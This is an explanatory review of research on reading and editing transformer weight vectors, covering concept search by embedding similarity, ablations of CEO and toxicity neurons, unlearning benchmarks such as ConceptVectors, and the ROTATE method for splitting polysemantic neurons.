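In every model, zeroing the keys nearest to "CEO" lowered accuracy on these questions far more than zeroing random keys did. In OPT-6.7B, zeroing the nearest 0.1% (about 524 keys) left accuracy at 69% on chief executives and 100% on capitals, while zeroing the same number of random keys left it at 98% on chief executives. Accuracy on chief executives fell to 29% when the nearest 0.5% were zeroed and to 11% at 1%.

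The order of the ranking also seems informative, because keys closer to the query did more damage per key. The first 524 keys cut the model's accuracy by about a third. The last 5,243, those between 1% and 2% in the ranking, cut the remaining accuracy by about a third, although there were ten times as many.

Some of the figures are noisy. GPT-2 medium scored 30% with 0.5% of its keys zeroed but 46% with 1% zeroed. The researchers zeroed fixed numbers of vectors, such as 500, 1,000 or 5,000, and interpolated to get results at round percentages. They ran the random ablation with five seeds in models below 10 billion parameters, but with only one in larger models. OPT-66B's control scores in the CEO experiment are all 72.73% or 81.82%, which are eight and nine elevenths. This suggests that its control had very few questions, perhaps only eleven.

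The method worked about equally well in small and large models. It also gave similar results for OPT-1.3B and two versions of it further trained to follow instructions. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not change where the knowledge is stored. The similar accuracy curves are consistent with that, but confirming it would require checking that the search returned the same vectors in all three models.

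GPT-NeoX-20B is the weakest case in the table. Zeroing the nearest 2% of its keys reduced accuracy on capitals to 71%, while zeroing random keys left it at 96%. The search therefore found keys that also affect facts unrelated to chief executives. The researchers suggest that longer training may have made the model's representations less sparse, so each vector serves more purposes, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that the method assumes tied embeddings, whereas GPT-NeoX-20B has separate input and output matrices.

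### Value vectors and other queries

Searching the value vectors for "CEO" gave less consistent results. In GPT-2 medium, zeroing the nearest 2% left accuracy on chief executives at 71%, not much below the 80% left by zeroing random vectors. In OPT-1.3B the search worked well, and zeroing the vectors it found left accuracy at 32% on chief executives and 96% on capitals. In OPT-6.7B, zeroing the nearest 1% left accuracy at 0% on chief executives and 3% on capitals, while zeroing as many random value vectors left it at 90% and 99%.

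The vectors nearest to "CEO" in OPT-6.7B must therefore include some that are necessary for almost everything the model does. This may be because token embeddings share a common component, so a search with one word also returns vectors that serve many others. The problem can't be equally severe for every query, because removing the vectors found by a search for stock tickers in the same value vectors left performance on capitals at 100%.

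The team also asked the models to name films' directors, novels' authors and companies' stock tickers. The separation was as clear for directors as for chief executives. With the nearest 2% of keys zeroed, OPT-6.7B scored 11% on directors and 99% on capitals. The ticker search was less selective in some models. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 46% on tickers and 50% on capitals, so the damage was hardly specific to tickers.

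In a harder task, ticker extraction, the model is given a text and must list the tickers of the companies it mentions. The researchers call the results promising, especially for value vectors in OPT-66B, but not for GPT-NeoX-20B. The task also requires the model to recognise company names in a passage, so a lower score could result from damage to its reading ability as well as to its knowledge of tickers.

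### Damage to related questions

The wider set of control questions showed that zeroing the keys found by the search for "CEO" also harms answers about tickers, and the reverse effect is larger. When the researchers zeroed the 2% of keys nearest to the ticker query in their five smaller models, accuracy fell by about 70% on chief executives and by 37 to 79% on tickers, depending on the model. Accuracy on capitals fell by only about 15%. Answers about authors and directors showed a similar link.

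This pattern is easier to explain if the search finds vectors for a broad topic, such as companies or creative works, rather than for a single relation. Capitals are a poor test of the difference because they belong to neither topic. A topic is too broad a target for someone who wants to remove outdated chief executives from a model but keep its knowledge of stock tickers.

A query can be only loosely related to the task used to test it. In one test, the researchers zeroed the vectors nearest to the token "0" and gave the models addition and subtraction problems. In OPT-66B and Bloom-176B, performance fell more on arithmetic than on capitals, while the effect was less clear in GPT-NeoX-20B. The token "0" does not express addition, so the search may have found neurons that help the model read or write digits. A model that can't read "20" will fail at 20 + 7 even if whatever it uses to add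 is intact.

### Which layers the search selects

Many of the vectors selected by the search came from the first and last layers, but the pattern differed between model families. If the search simply picked vectors close to the embedding and unembedding matrices, almost all of its results would come from those layers. In the OPT models, however, the keys nearest to "CEO" were also common about a third of the way up the network, between layers 5 and 10 of 32 in OPT-6.7B. Most of the selected value vectors in OPT were at the two ends of the network. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the selected keys were concentrated in the first layers and the selected value vectors in the last.

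Armengol-Estapé and colleagues read the early peak in OPT-6.7B as a hint that the model begins to process the concept there. The ablations do not test this, because they zero vectors from all layers at once. The search could also miss layers that represent chief executives in different coordinates from the embeddings. The layer counts therefore show where weights resemble the embedding of "CEO", which may not be where the model does most of its processing of the concept.

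### Toxic language

The same team also used the method on a behaviour, the production of toxic text. They averaged the embeddings of 24 offensive tokens into one query, zeroed the vectors nearest to it in four OPT models, and had the models continue 600 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier rated each continuation on six kinds of toxicity, and the team counted a continuation as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5.

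Zeroing 1% of the value vectors reduced toxic output by more than 35%, whereas zeroing random ones changed nothing. Zeroing keys had no significant effect, although keys gave the more reliable results in the CEO experiments. A plausible reason is that toxicity is measured in the model's output, while "CEO" appears in the question. A neuron whose value vector resembles an insult makes the model more likely to output that insult. A neuron whose key resembles "CEO" activates when the word appears, but one whose value vector resembles "CEO" promotes the word itself, which is never the right answer. This explanation is incomplete, since the value search did work in OPT-1.3B, perhaps because later layers use the output of those neurons.

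Zeroing value vectors reduced toxicity but also made the models worse at predicting text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, zeroing about 1% of the vectors raised perplexity on toxic prompts from 31.8 to 49.0, and on Wikipedia text from 11.2 to 15.1. The Wikipedia increase, which the researchers describe as minor, is 35%, compared with 54% on toxic prompts. In OPT-6.7B, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.6 to 64.1. A model damaged that badly might produce fewer insults because all its text is less coherent, so its lower toxicity is weak evidence that the search found toxicity in particular. The researchers suggest that larger models may encode broad concepts less sparsely, or that an averaged embedding may not be a good query for them.

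The selected value vectors were mostly in early layers, unlike those for most other queries. *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports evidence of toxic memories in the early MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Editing them cut toxic generations from 63% to 29%, while perplexity on the adversarial prompts rose from 78 to 106. Deletions guided by the localisation balanced toxicity and perplexity better than random edits to early layers, so the choice of vectors mattered as well as the choice of layers.

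### Searching the token lists by keyword

An older method searches the words that weight vectors decode to, instead of the vectors themselves. *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) stores the top projected tokens of every value vector in GPT-2 and treats each list as a small document. A user types keywords, and BM25, a standard text-search formula, ranks the lists by how well they match.

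Their main example starts from the prompt "My wife is working as a", which GPT-2 completed with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". The researchers searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two value vectors with coherent lists, one in layer 10 and one in layer 17. When they raised both vectors' activations to the highest value in their layers, the top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". For restaurant reviews, they searched for words such as "superb" or "terrible" and added similar vectors from the same clusters, giving five or six for each sentiment. The interventions changed the tone of the continuations they showed but sometimes made the prose worse, as in "good, good food, good staff, good people". The researchers demonstrated the method on a few prompts and gave no count of how often it fails.

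Keyword search finds a vector only if the exact query word appears near the top of the vector's list, so a query for "CEO" misses a vector whose list contains only "chairman" and "president". An embedding search can find that vector if the words' embeddings are similar enough. It also covers keys, while LM-Debugger indexes only value vectors. But a person using LM-Debugger reads the results and discards incoherent ones, whereas the embedding search accepts all of the top k results. *KnowledgeDebugger* keeps the keyword search and extends the tool to other transformers. Its demonstration on Llama 3.1 only edits a single fact, so it does not show how well concept search works on that model.

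The number of vectors also differs greatly. Geva and colleagues nearly halved GPT-2's toxic output by switching on ten value vectors for harmless words, rather than removing toxic ones. In OPT-1.3B, 1% of the value vectors is about 1,966. Removal tests whether the model needs certain neurons, whereas switching on a few can override a prediction even if the model doesn't normally use them. Changing the output by removal may require far more vectors because other neurons can do the same work.

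### Interpreting the loss of chief executives

The experiments are good evidence that similarity to an embedding predicts what a weight vector is used for, because the gap between targeted and random ablation is large and appears in all eight models. It is much less clear that the method locates the stored names of chief executives.

The query names no particular company or person. If the question contains the word "CEO", a simpler explanation is that zeroing these keys stops the model from recognizing what the question asks for. The names could still be in the weights, but that question would no longer retrieve them. Asking "Who runs Apple?" or "Which company does Tim Cook lead?" would help distinguish these possibilities.

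An activation-based study supports the idea that some neurons serve the relation itself. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked in Llama 2 for neurons whose activity distinguished prompts about one relation, such as "CEO of", from prompts about others. For each of 12 relations, they silenced 3,000 of the 835,584 MLP units in the 7-billion-parameter model (they count the outputs of all three MLP matrices as units). They then tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects did not appear in the selection prompts. Accuracy fell for most relations, and the units could not have been chosen for storing the tested facts because the selection prompts shared no subjects with them.

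Their study also shows why it is risky to credit each removed vector with a share of the knowledge. The model answered 11 of the held-out CEO questions correctly with 1,000 units silenced but wrongly with 3,000. When Liu and colleagues silenced only the additional 2,000, the model failed on two of the 11, so the other nine failures required silencing both groups together. A search that zeroes 10,486 keys, or about 21 for each company in the data, may likewise work by removing the model's alternative ways of producing the answer.

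The model's knowledge of chief executives may also be easier to damage than its knowledge of capitals. Zeroing a random 2% of the keys in OPT-6.7B reduced its accuracy on chief executives by 13%, but on capitals by only 2%. Frequency in the training data might explain this. In most relations, Liu and colleagues found that facts the model still recalled after the ablation appeared more often in a large open text collection than those it lost, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger of their two models. Capitals are probably mentioned more often than most chief executives. Fragility alone can't explain the fall to 7%, but it exaggerates the contrast with the control. A fairer test would use control questions that lose as much accuracy as the target questions under random damage, and would draw the random keys from the same layers as the selected ones.

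*NEAT* (2025) also describes a concept by a list of words, but it ranks neurons by their effect on the probabilities of those words rather than by similarity. It silences each neuron in turn and measures how much the probabilities change, which requires running the model on inputs. It counts only each neuron's direct effect on the output, so it could miss a neuron that matters because a later layer responds to it.

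### Newer models

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested only models with ordinary MLPs. They left out Llama because the theory they relied on does not cover the extra weights in gated MLPs. No later study appears to have repeated the CEO search on a gated model.

Gerstner and Schütze show that such models can be analyzed statically, and Avrahamy and colleagues found readable concepts in gate vectors of Gemma 2. But repeating the search would require comparing the query with both key vectors of each neuron. It would also require checking both ends of the ranking for input and value vectors, because their signs are arbitrary.

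The closest later test is *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and GPT-2 medium. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, here to make it less toxic. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, then used its weight vector as the query and took the 256 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity. Their search was only partly static because the query came from activations. They also picked out value vectors with a toxic word among their top ten tokens, and found 59 in GPT-2 medium but only 7 in Llama, 3 in Gemma and 14 in Mistral.

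To measure how much these neurons contributed to the effect of DPO, the team set their activations to their post-DPO averages and left the rest of the model unchanged. The 256 neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Many other neurons contributed, including some whose value vectors pointed away from toxicity, which a search for the nearest vectors would not return. A concept's nearest value vectors can therefore be a small part of how a model controls the corresponding behaviour. Removing the 256 neurons might still have a larger effect, because DPO had only adjusted their activations.

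DPO also barely changes the vectors being searched. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after DPO and found cosine similarities above 0.99 for all parameters, including the toxic value vectors. Together, the small changes were enough to reduce toxic output. A search of the weights would return almost the same toxic vectors in both models, even though the model produces much less toxic text after DPO.

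## Does damaging one weight vector remove what the model knows about a concept?

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues zeroed thousands of keys to stop a model from naming chief executives. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) damaged only one value vector for each concept. The concepts were concrete, such as Harry Potter, Netflix and the Olympic Games.

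Hong and colleagues wanted to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, such as private data or the contents of a copyrighted book. Developers usually judge unlearning by asking the model questions. They argue that this isn't enough, because a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the information needed to produce it. Checking the weights requires knowing where to look, so Hong and colleagues built ConceptVectors, a benchmark that pairs each concept with a concept vector, a value vector whose top projected tokens clearly relate to that concept.

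### From 352,256 vectors to 285

The benchmark covers two open models, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. Each has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 value vectors. The researchers narrowed these down in four steps:

1. In each layer, rank the value vectors by the average score they give to all the tokens in the vocabulary, and drop 30% of them. About 247,000 remain in each model.
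2. Give the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector to GPT-4, which rates from 0 to 1 how strongly they concentrate on one specialised topic. Keep the vectors that score above 0.85.
3. Read the surviving lists and keep those that clearly express one specific concept. The researchers kept vectors only from the middle and upper layers, because those in early layers tended to be general ("Italian culture") or grammatical (plural verbs).
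4. Damage each vector with random noise, and keep it only if the model's answers about the concept change much more than its answers about other things.

The first three steps, which are static, produced 130 candidates in Llama (about one in 2,700 value vectors) and 245 in OLMo (about one in 1,400). The noise test then eliminated 19.2% of the Llama candidates and 26.5% of the OLMo candidates, leaving 105 and 180 vectors, or 285 in total.

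The Harry Potter vector in Llama belongs to neuron 10,513 of layer 20. Its top tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row", "Vol", "Ministry", "Herm", "wand" and "magic". Several are the beginnings of names (Hogwarts, Rowling, Voldemort, Hermione), as expected for a concept without a token of its own. Hong and colleagues also give Harry Potter token lists from five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

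The first step is the hardest to justify. It ranks vectors by average score, based on the researchers' intuition that a high average shows that a vector strongly promotes a specific concept. The average of **v** · **e**(w) over all tokens is the dot product of **v** with the average embedding, and the softmax ignores any amount that a vector adds to every token equally. A vector could therefore have a low average and still strongly promote twenty words about wizards. Both models also have gated MLPs, where the sign of a value vector is arbitrary. A vector may therefore be at the wrong end of the ranking, with its concept at the bottom of its token list, which GPT-4 did not check. The search probably missed some concept vectors for this reason.

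### How the noise test works

To damage a vector, the researchers add random noise to each of its 4,096 entries, drawing each value separately from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. They leave the rest of the model unchanged. They then ask the model ten questions that GPT-4 wrote about the concept, along with questions about five other concepts.

They compare the damaged model's answers with the intact model's using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. A BLEU of 1 means the damage didn't change the wording. BLEU doesn't directly measure whether an answer is true, since rewording a correct answer lowers the score and repeating a wrong answer exactly does not. A vector passes the test if, after it is damaged, BLEU is more than 0.2 lower on questions about the concept than on unrelated questions.

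About 81% of the Llama candidates and 73% of the OLMo candidates passed. These pass rates are the study's best evidence that a readable token list predicts what a neuron affects, because the researchers chose the candidates only by reading their lists.

### Suppression and erasure

Hong and colleagues also applied several existing unlearning methods to each concept, then examined both the model's answers and the concept vector. Three of the methods in the table below fine-tune the model. Gradient difference makes it worse at predicting Wikipedia articles about the concept while keeping its predictions on other text steady. DPO trains it to respond to prompts about the concept with text about something else. NPO+KL lowers the probability of its old responses and penalizes drift from the original model; the version shown could change only value vectors. MEMIT is an editing method that rewrites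 MLP weights in a few layers to remove listed facts. RMU disrupts the model's activations on text about the concept, here in the concept vector's layer and the two before it. The last row, Needle, is the researchers' name for the noise itself.

List overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the vector's top tokens before and after damage, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For lists of 200 tokens, a value of 0.98 means about 198 are the same. The other columns give BLEU.

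| Method | Llama: list overlap | Llama: concept | Llama: unrelated | OLMo: list overlap | OLMo: concept | OLMo: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 | 0.969 | 0.148 | 0.059 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 | 0.971 | 0.159 | 0.066 |
| NPO+KL, value vectors only | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 | 0.968 | 0.205 | 0.279 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 | 0.592 | 0.053 | 0.319 |
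| RMU (enhanced) | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 | 0.750 | 0.127 | 0.239 |
| Noise in one vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 | 0.024 | 0.331 | 0.786 |

Fine-tuning greatly changed the answers but barely changed the concept vectors. For every gradient-based or preference-based fine-tuning method, the overlap stayed between 0.96 and 0.99, even when training could change only value vectors. MEMIT partly changed the lists, and the noise nearly erased them.

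The researchers conclude that fine-tuning suppresses knowledge without erasing it. The model no longer produces the knowledge, but the weights that supplied it are still there. Measurements of the neurons' activity support this. For ten concepts in Llama, the concept vector's average activation on questions about its concept was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. The neuron was therefore still adding the same vector to the stream, at 86% or 57% of its former strength, and other changes in the model must have helped keep the content out of the answers. Suppressed knowledge can resurface when the vector remains. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), whose own method edits many vectors, also describes earlier methods as achieving only superficial erasure.

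Fine-tuning methods may have erased some knowledge of a concept even if the concept vector is intact. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these methods may have altered other weights that encode the concept, including some in attention, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

The fine-tuned models are also a weak comparison for judging specificity, because fine-tuning did not selectively remove the concept. Their answers to unrelated questions changed almost as much as their answers about the concept. In OLMo, gradient difference and DPO changed the unrelated answers more. BLEU may exaggerate the changes in unrelated answers, because fine-tuning can alter a model's general phrasing.

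### What the noise does to a neuron

Adding noise to a concept's vector lowered BLEU on questions about that concept to about 0.53 in Llama and 0.33 in OLMo, although the vector makes up less than 0.001% of the model's weights. When the researchers added noise to a randomly chosen concept vector instead, the score stayed close to 1.

It is less clear that the model answers badly because it has lost what the vector stored. Adding noise doesn't take the original vector away. It buries it under something larger. Random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions form a vector about 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4 long, close to the average distance of 6.5 that the researchers measured in Llama. The average cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.194. Since random noise is nearly perpendicular to the original vector, this cosine is roughly

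|**v**| / √(|**v**|² + |noise|²)

which implies that the original vector was only about 1.3 long. The noise was therefore about five times as long as the vector it damaged, and in OLMo the same calculation gives a factor of about 22.

After noise is added to a neuron's value vector, the neuron adds a large random vector to the residual stream whenever it fires. If it fires mainly on text about Harry Potter, the noise will spoil answers about Harry Potter and little else, even if the original value vector contributed almost nothing to them. Damaging a neuron with an unreadable token list that fired on the same text might do just as much harm. The noise test is therefore good evidence that the key is selective, but poor evidence of how much knowledge the value vector holds. Zeroing the vector would test that better, because it removes the neuron's contribution without adding noise.

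The sample answers fit this explanation. Asked which school Harry Potter attends, the original Llama names Hogwarts. After gradient difference, it gives a fluent but false answer, "Watford Boarding School for Magical Children". After damage to the vector, it produces fragments and stray letters, and on another Harry Potter question it repeats the letter R dozens of times. A model that had only forgotten the books would more likely guess or say it didn't know. In another example, the damaged model can still describe Amazon's Alexa as a voice assistant but can't name the Echo, the speaker it runs on.

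These samples also appear in the preprint *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024). In that work, after adding the noise, the researchers also trained the damaged vector to make the model worse at predicting text about the concept. This extra training may have contributed to the gibberish.

### How specific the damage is

The preprint and the published version of the study report very different levels of specificity. In the preprint, the damaged Llama scored 0.46 on the concept's questions and 0.53 on unrelated ones, a difference of only 0.07. OLMo scored 0.31 and 0.45. The token lists had almost completely changed, with overlaps of 0.02 and 0.01, but about half of the wording in answers about other subjects had changed too. In the published version, which describes the damage as noise alone, the differences are 0.41 in Llama and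 0.45 in OLMo. The most likely reason is that the extra training in the preprint turned the vector into something that disrupts text in general. If so, specificity depends on the method of damage as well as the choice of vector.

In the preprint, the researchers conceded that every method they tested, including their own, also harmed answers about other concepts. In the published paper, they note that damaging the vector gives the widest gap of any method and argue that it offers the best trade-off between removing the target concept and preserving knowledge of others. The published figures support this comparison. The next widest gap, for one version of MEMIT, is 31 points in Llama and 27 in OLMo.

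But the selection rule guarantees part of this gap. The benchmark includes only vectors for which noise had already produced a difference of more than 0.2, and the final evaluation uses the same kind of noise and the same collection of questions. The average gap of 0.41 or 0.45 therefore leaves out the 90 candidates that failed this test of specificity.

The unrelated questions are also a weak control, because they cover five other concepts that may have nothing in common with the target. Llama has separate concept vectors for opioids and heroin in neighbouring layers, and the token lists for both contain "op", "morph", "omorph" and "drug". Damaging the opioid vector could well harm answers about heroin, but questions about Netflix or the Olympic Games would not reveal this. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tests neighbouring concepts separately from unrelated ones.

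Hong and colleagues accept that a concept vector may hold only part of the knowledge about its concept, or may encode other concepts too. They also name superposition as a limitation. They argue that the benchmark doesn't need a perfect match between vector and concept, because a thorough unlearning method has to change any vector that contains an essential part of the knowledge, even though changing that vector alone won't remove everything.

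### Concepts without a clear vector

The benchmark includes a concept only if the search found a clear vector for it, so it can't show how common such vectors are. The count of 105 in Llama depends on the 30% cut, the GPT-4 threshold, the choice of layers and the researchers' view of what counts as specific, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the model stores this way. ConceptVectors requires a list of 200 tokens that concentrates on one topic, a far stricter standard than the four related tokens out of thirty in Geva and colleagues' 2022 study.

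The search starts with vectors and keeps those that a reader can name, so it doesn't show how many concepts have a vector. A concept that the model spreads over fifty neurons, with a few relevant tokens in each neuron's list, would never enter the benchmark. The selection also favours well-known subjects. Countries are the largest category in Llama, at 13.3%, and technology is the largest in OLMo, at 19.9%. The researchers suggest that a model may store rarer knowledge in a less obvious way.

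Hong and colleagues say that their benchmark is not exhaustive and that selective vectors may not exist for some concepts. They chose concepts that have such vectors because any effective unlearning method should handle knowledge that is easy to find and clearly affects the model's answers. This is a reasonable defence of an unlearning benchmark, since a method that fails on the easy cases is unlikely to do better on the hard ones. It doesn't show that models generally keep concepts in single vectors, and they leave the question of when such vectors exist to future work.

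### Does unlearning have to change the vector?

The defence of the benchmark rests on the premise that a model can't truly unlearn a concept while its concept vector stays the same. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. To know in advance where the models held certain knowledge, they trained only a random 10% of the value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on questions and answers about fictitious authors. They then tried to remove the knowledge with four unlearning methods, updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

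The choice of vectors made no significant difference. With one method in Llama, for example, a combined score for forgetting the target and retaining the rest was 0.593 for the correct vectors and 0.586 for the wrong ones. In another test, the researchers trained the selected vectors to make each MLP layer's output match that of a model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. Updating the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as updating the correct ones.

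These tests measure what the model computes and outputs after unlearning, and suppressing the knowledge without removing it could produce the same results. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the knowledge would come back. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The researchers planted personal details of invented people in randomly chosen individual weights, then applied current unlearning methods. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could resurface. A simple gradient-based method erased the details much more robustly when the researchers restricted it to the correct weights. Finding the right weights may therefore be very important for lasting removal, even if it matters little for stopping the answers.

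Boglioni and colleagues planted the knowledge because they saw no other way to be sure of its location. If researchers find the knowledge with one method and treat the result as the truth, they can measure only how well other methods agree with it. ConceptVectors has a version of this problem, because it uses vocabulary projection both to select the vectors and to measure whether their content is gone. Planting avoids this circularity but is less realistic, since ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to weights that someone chose beforehand.

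## How can weights be read when one neuron mixes several concepts?

A token list is easy to read when it contains a single concept, but most neurons are polysemantic, so their lists mix several concepts or show no pattern. For example, neuron 9,005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has strong positive activations on code and formal text about plus and minus signs, and strong negative activations on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Avrahamy and colleagues use this neuron to illustrate ROTATE, a static method that splits one weight vector into several directions, each with its own readable token list.

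### Vocabulary kurtosis

To search for readable directions automatically, ROTATE needs a number that is high when a direction is readable. Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution owes to a few extreme values. They project a vector into the vocabulary, which gives each token w a score z(w). If μ is the mean of these scores and σ their standard deviation, the vocabulary kurtosis is

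Kurt(**z**) = average over all tokens of ((z(w) − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 sets the kurtosis of a bell curve to zero. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If 20 of the tokens, such as words about wizards, score 10 instead, the kurtosis rises from about 0 to about 13. The result is the same if those tokens score −10, because the fourth power removes the sign. This makes kurtosis suitable for gated neurons, whose value vectors have an arbitrary sign. The formula also subtracts the mean, which avoids the weakness of the average score that Hong and colleagues used to discard vectors in ConceptVectors.

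Mixing concepts lowers kurtosis. If a vector is the sum of n equally strong directions whose token scores are statistically independent, its kurtosis is their average kurtosis divided by n. For example, five directions that each have a kurtosis of 13 would add up to a neuron with a kurtosis of 2.6. This suggests that one can undo the mixing by looking near the neuron's vector for directions with higher kurtosis.

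To check that kurtosis tracks readability, Avrahamy and colleagues compared the vectors in ConceptVectors with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. This result was likely, since GPT-4 had picked those vectors because their top tokens concentrate on one topic. It also doesn't show that every neuron with high kurtosis has one clear concept. The top 10% of a single Llama layer by kurtosis contains about 1,100 neurons, while the benchmark has 105 concept vectors for the entire model. Most neurons with high kurtosis must therefore either lack one clear concept or have been missed by the benchmark's filters.

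### How ROTATE splits a neuron

Given a neuron's weight vector **w**, ROTATE looks for a vector **v** of the same length that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(**z**)) + 1 − cos(**w**, **v**)

where **z** is the vocabulary projection of **v**. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the second penalises directions that point away from the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the search could settle on any sharply peaked direction, whether or not it had anything to do with the neuron.

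To keep the length of **v** fixed, the method obtains it from **w** by a Householder reflection, **v** = R**w**, with

R = I − 2**hh**ᵀ / |**h**|²

This gives the mirror image of **w** in the plane perpendicular to **h**. For example, with **w** = (2, 1, 0) and **h** = (0, 1, 0), **v** is (2, −1, 0), which has the same length as **w** and a cosine of 0.6 with it. Gradient descent adjusts **h** and keeps **w** fixed. Despite the method's name, this is a reflection, not strictly a rotation, but one reflection can still reach every candidate because setting **h** = **w** − **v** takes **w** to any other vector **v** of the same length. Combining two reflections, which makes a true rotation, gave practically identical results.

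The full procedure for one weight vector is:

1. Start from a random **h** and minimise L, with at most 3,000 steps of gradient descent. The resulting **v** is called a vocabulary channel.
2. Find the tokens whose scores in this channel lie far from the mean (more than four standard deviations in the best setting) and mask them, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
3. Repeat with the remaining tokens, for 50 rounds in the main experiments.

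Without the masking, the search kept returning to the same direction, and 20 rounds accounted for an average of 19% of the neuron's length, compared with 78% with masking. Subtracting each channel from **w** before the next round, the usual approach in related statistical methods, worked less well than masking. ROTATE never runs the language model, and processing one layer of Gemma 2 2B took about 3.8 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

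In neuron 9,005, the method found a gate channel with the tokens "until" and "Until" and another with "negative" and "Negative". The input vector has channels for the same two themes. On the sentence about 1817, the gate responds to "until" while the input vector's dot product is negative, so the activation is −4.53. The neuron therefore promotes the tokens at the bottom of its value vector's list, including "wasn't", "until" and "wait". On code that compares numbers, the activation is positive and the neuron promotes "negative" and "positive". The neuron has two fairly coherent functions, one for each sign of its activation, and its two sets of channels separate them.

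Repeated searches find similar channels. The researchers ran the method on 50 neurons from four random starting points and matched the channels between runs. Matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The channels are therefore not accidents of initialisation, but they could still be directions that are easy to find near almost any vector.

Two other figures in the study leave that possibility open. The 50 channels together reconstruct the direction of the original vector **w** with a cosine above 0.95, but this may not show that they are its parts, because the loss pulls every channel towards **w**. In the tuning runs, the average cosine between channels was about 0.22. If that similarity comes from a shared component along **w**, averaging 50 such channels would give a cosine of about 0.97 with **w** even if the rest of each channel were random.

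In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the top 200 in the neuron's own list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that channels reveal tokens that ordinary projection misses. But random tokens would have a median rank of 128,000, so the neuron's list provides little evidence that these tokens belong to the neuron. That evidence has to come from tests of the neuron's behaviour.

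### Testing the channels on text

The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model first described each gate channel in words. For the faithfulness test, a language model then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the fitting sentences.

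The completeness test used 100 of the 1,000 texts that activated each neuron most. Each text was assigned to the channel with the largest dot product with the residual stream. Given the text, a language model then chose among five descriptions, one for the assigned channel and four from other neurons. The score is how often it chose the assigned channel's description, with 20% expected by chance.

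The comparison method uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained on a model's activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers used SAEs trained on the residual stream. For each neuron, they selected the 15 features that had the highest dot product with its weight vector and treated these as the counterpart to the neuron's channels. The table shows the better of two versions of this method, which differ in how they describe features.

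| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Faithfulness: SAE | Faithfulness: random | Completeness: ROTATE | Completeness: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE did better in every layer, but in Gemma more than half of its channel descriptions failed the faithfulness test, and about a fifth of unrelated descriptions would pass, based on the random baseline. The completeness scores also include lucky guesses. If the judge guessed at random whenever it could not recognise the right description, it recognised the right one in 36% to 50% of cases. ROTATE may also have found a good match for each text more easily because it had 50 channels to choose from,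 rather than 15 features.

Optimisation clearly improves on plain vocabulary projection. On a smaller sample from Gemma, channels made by cutting each neuron's own token list into batches of 50 tokens scored only 0.10 on faithfulness and 4% on completeness, which is worse than guessing.

The channels come from the weights alone, but the model that described them was given both each channel's top 50 tokens and texts that strongly activate the channel, drawn from a collection of two million tokens. One of the two SAE versions used the same kinds of evidence, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The scores do not measure how well someone could predict a neuron's behaviour from the token lists alone.

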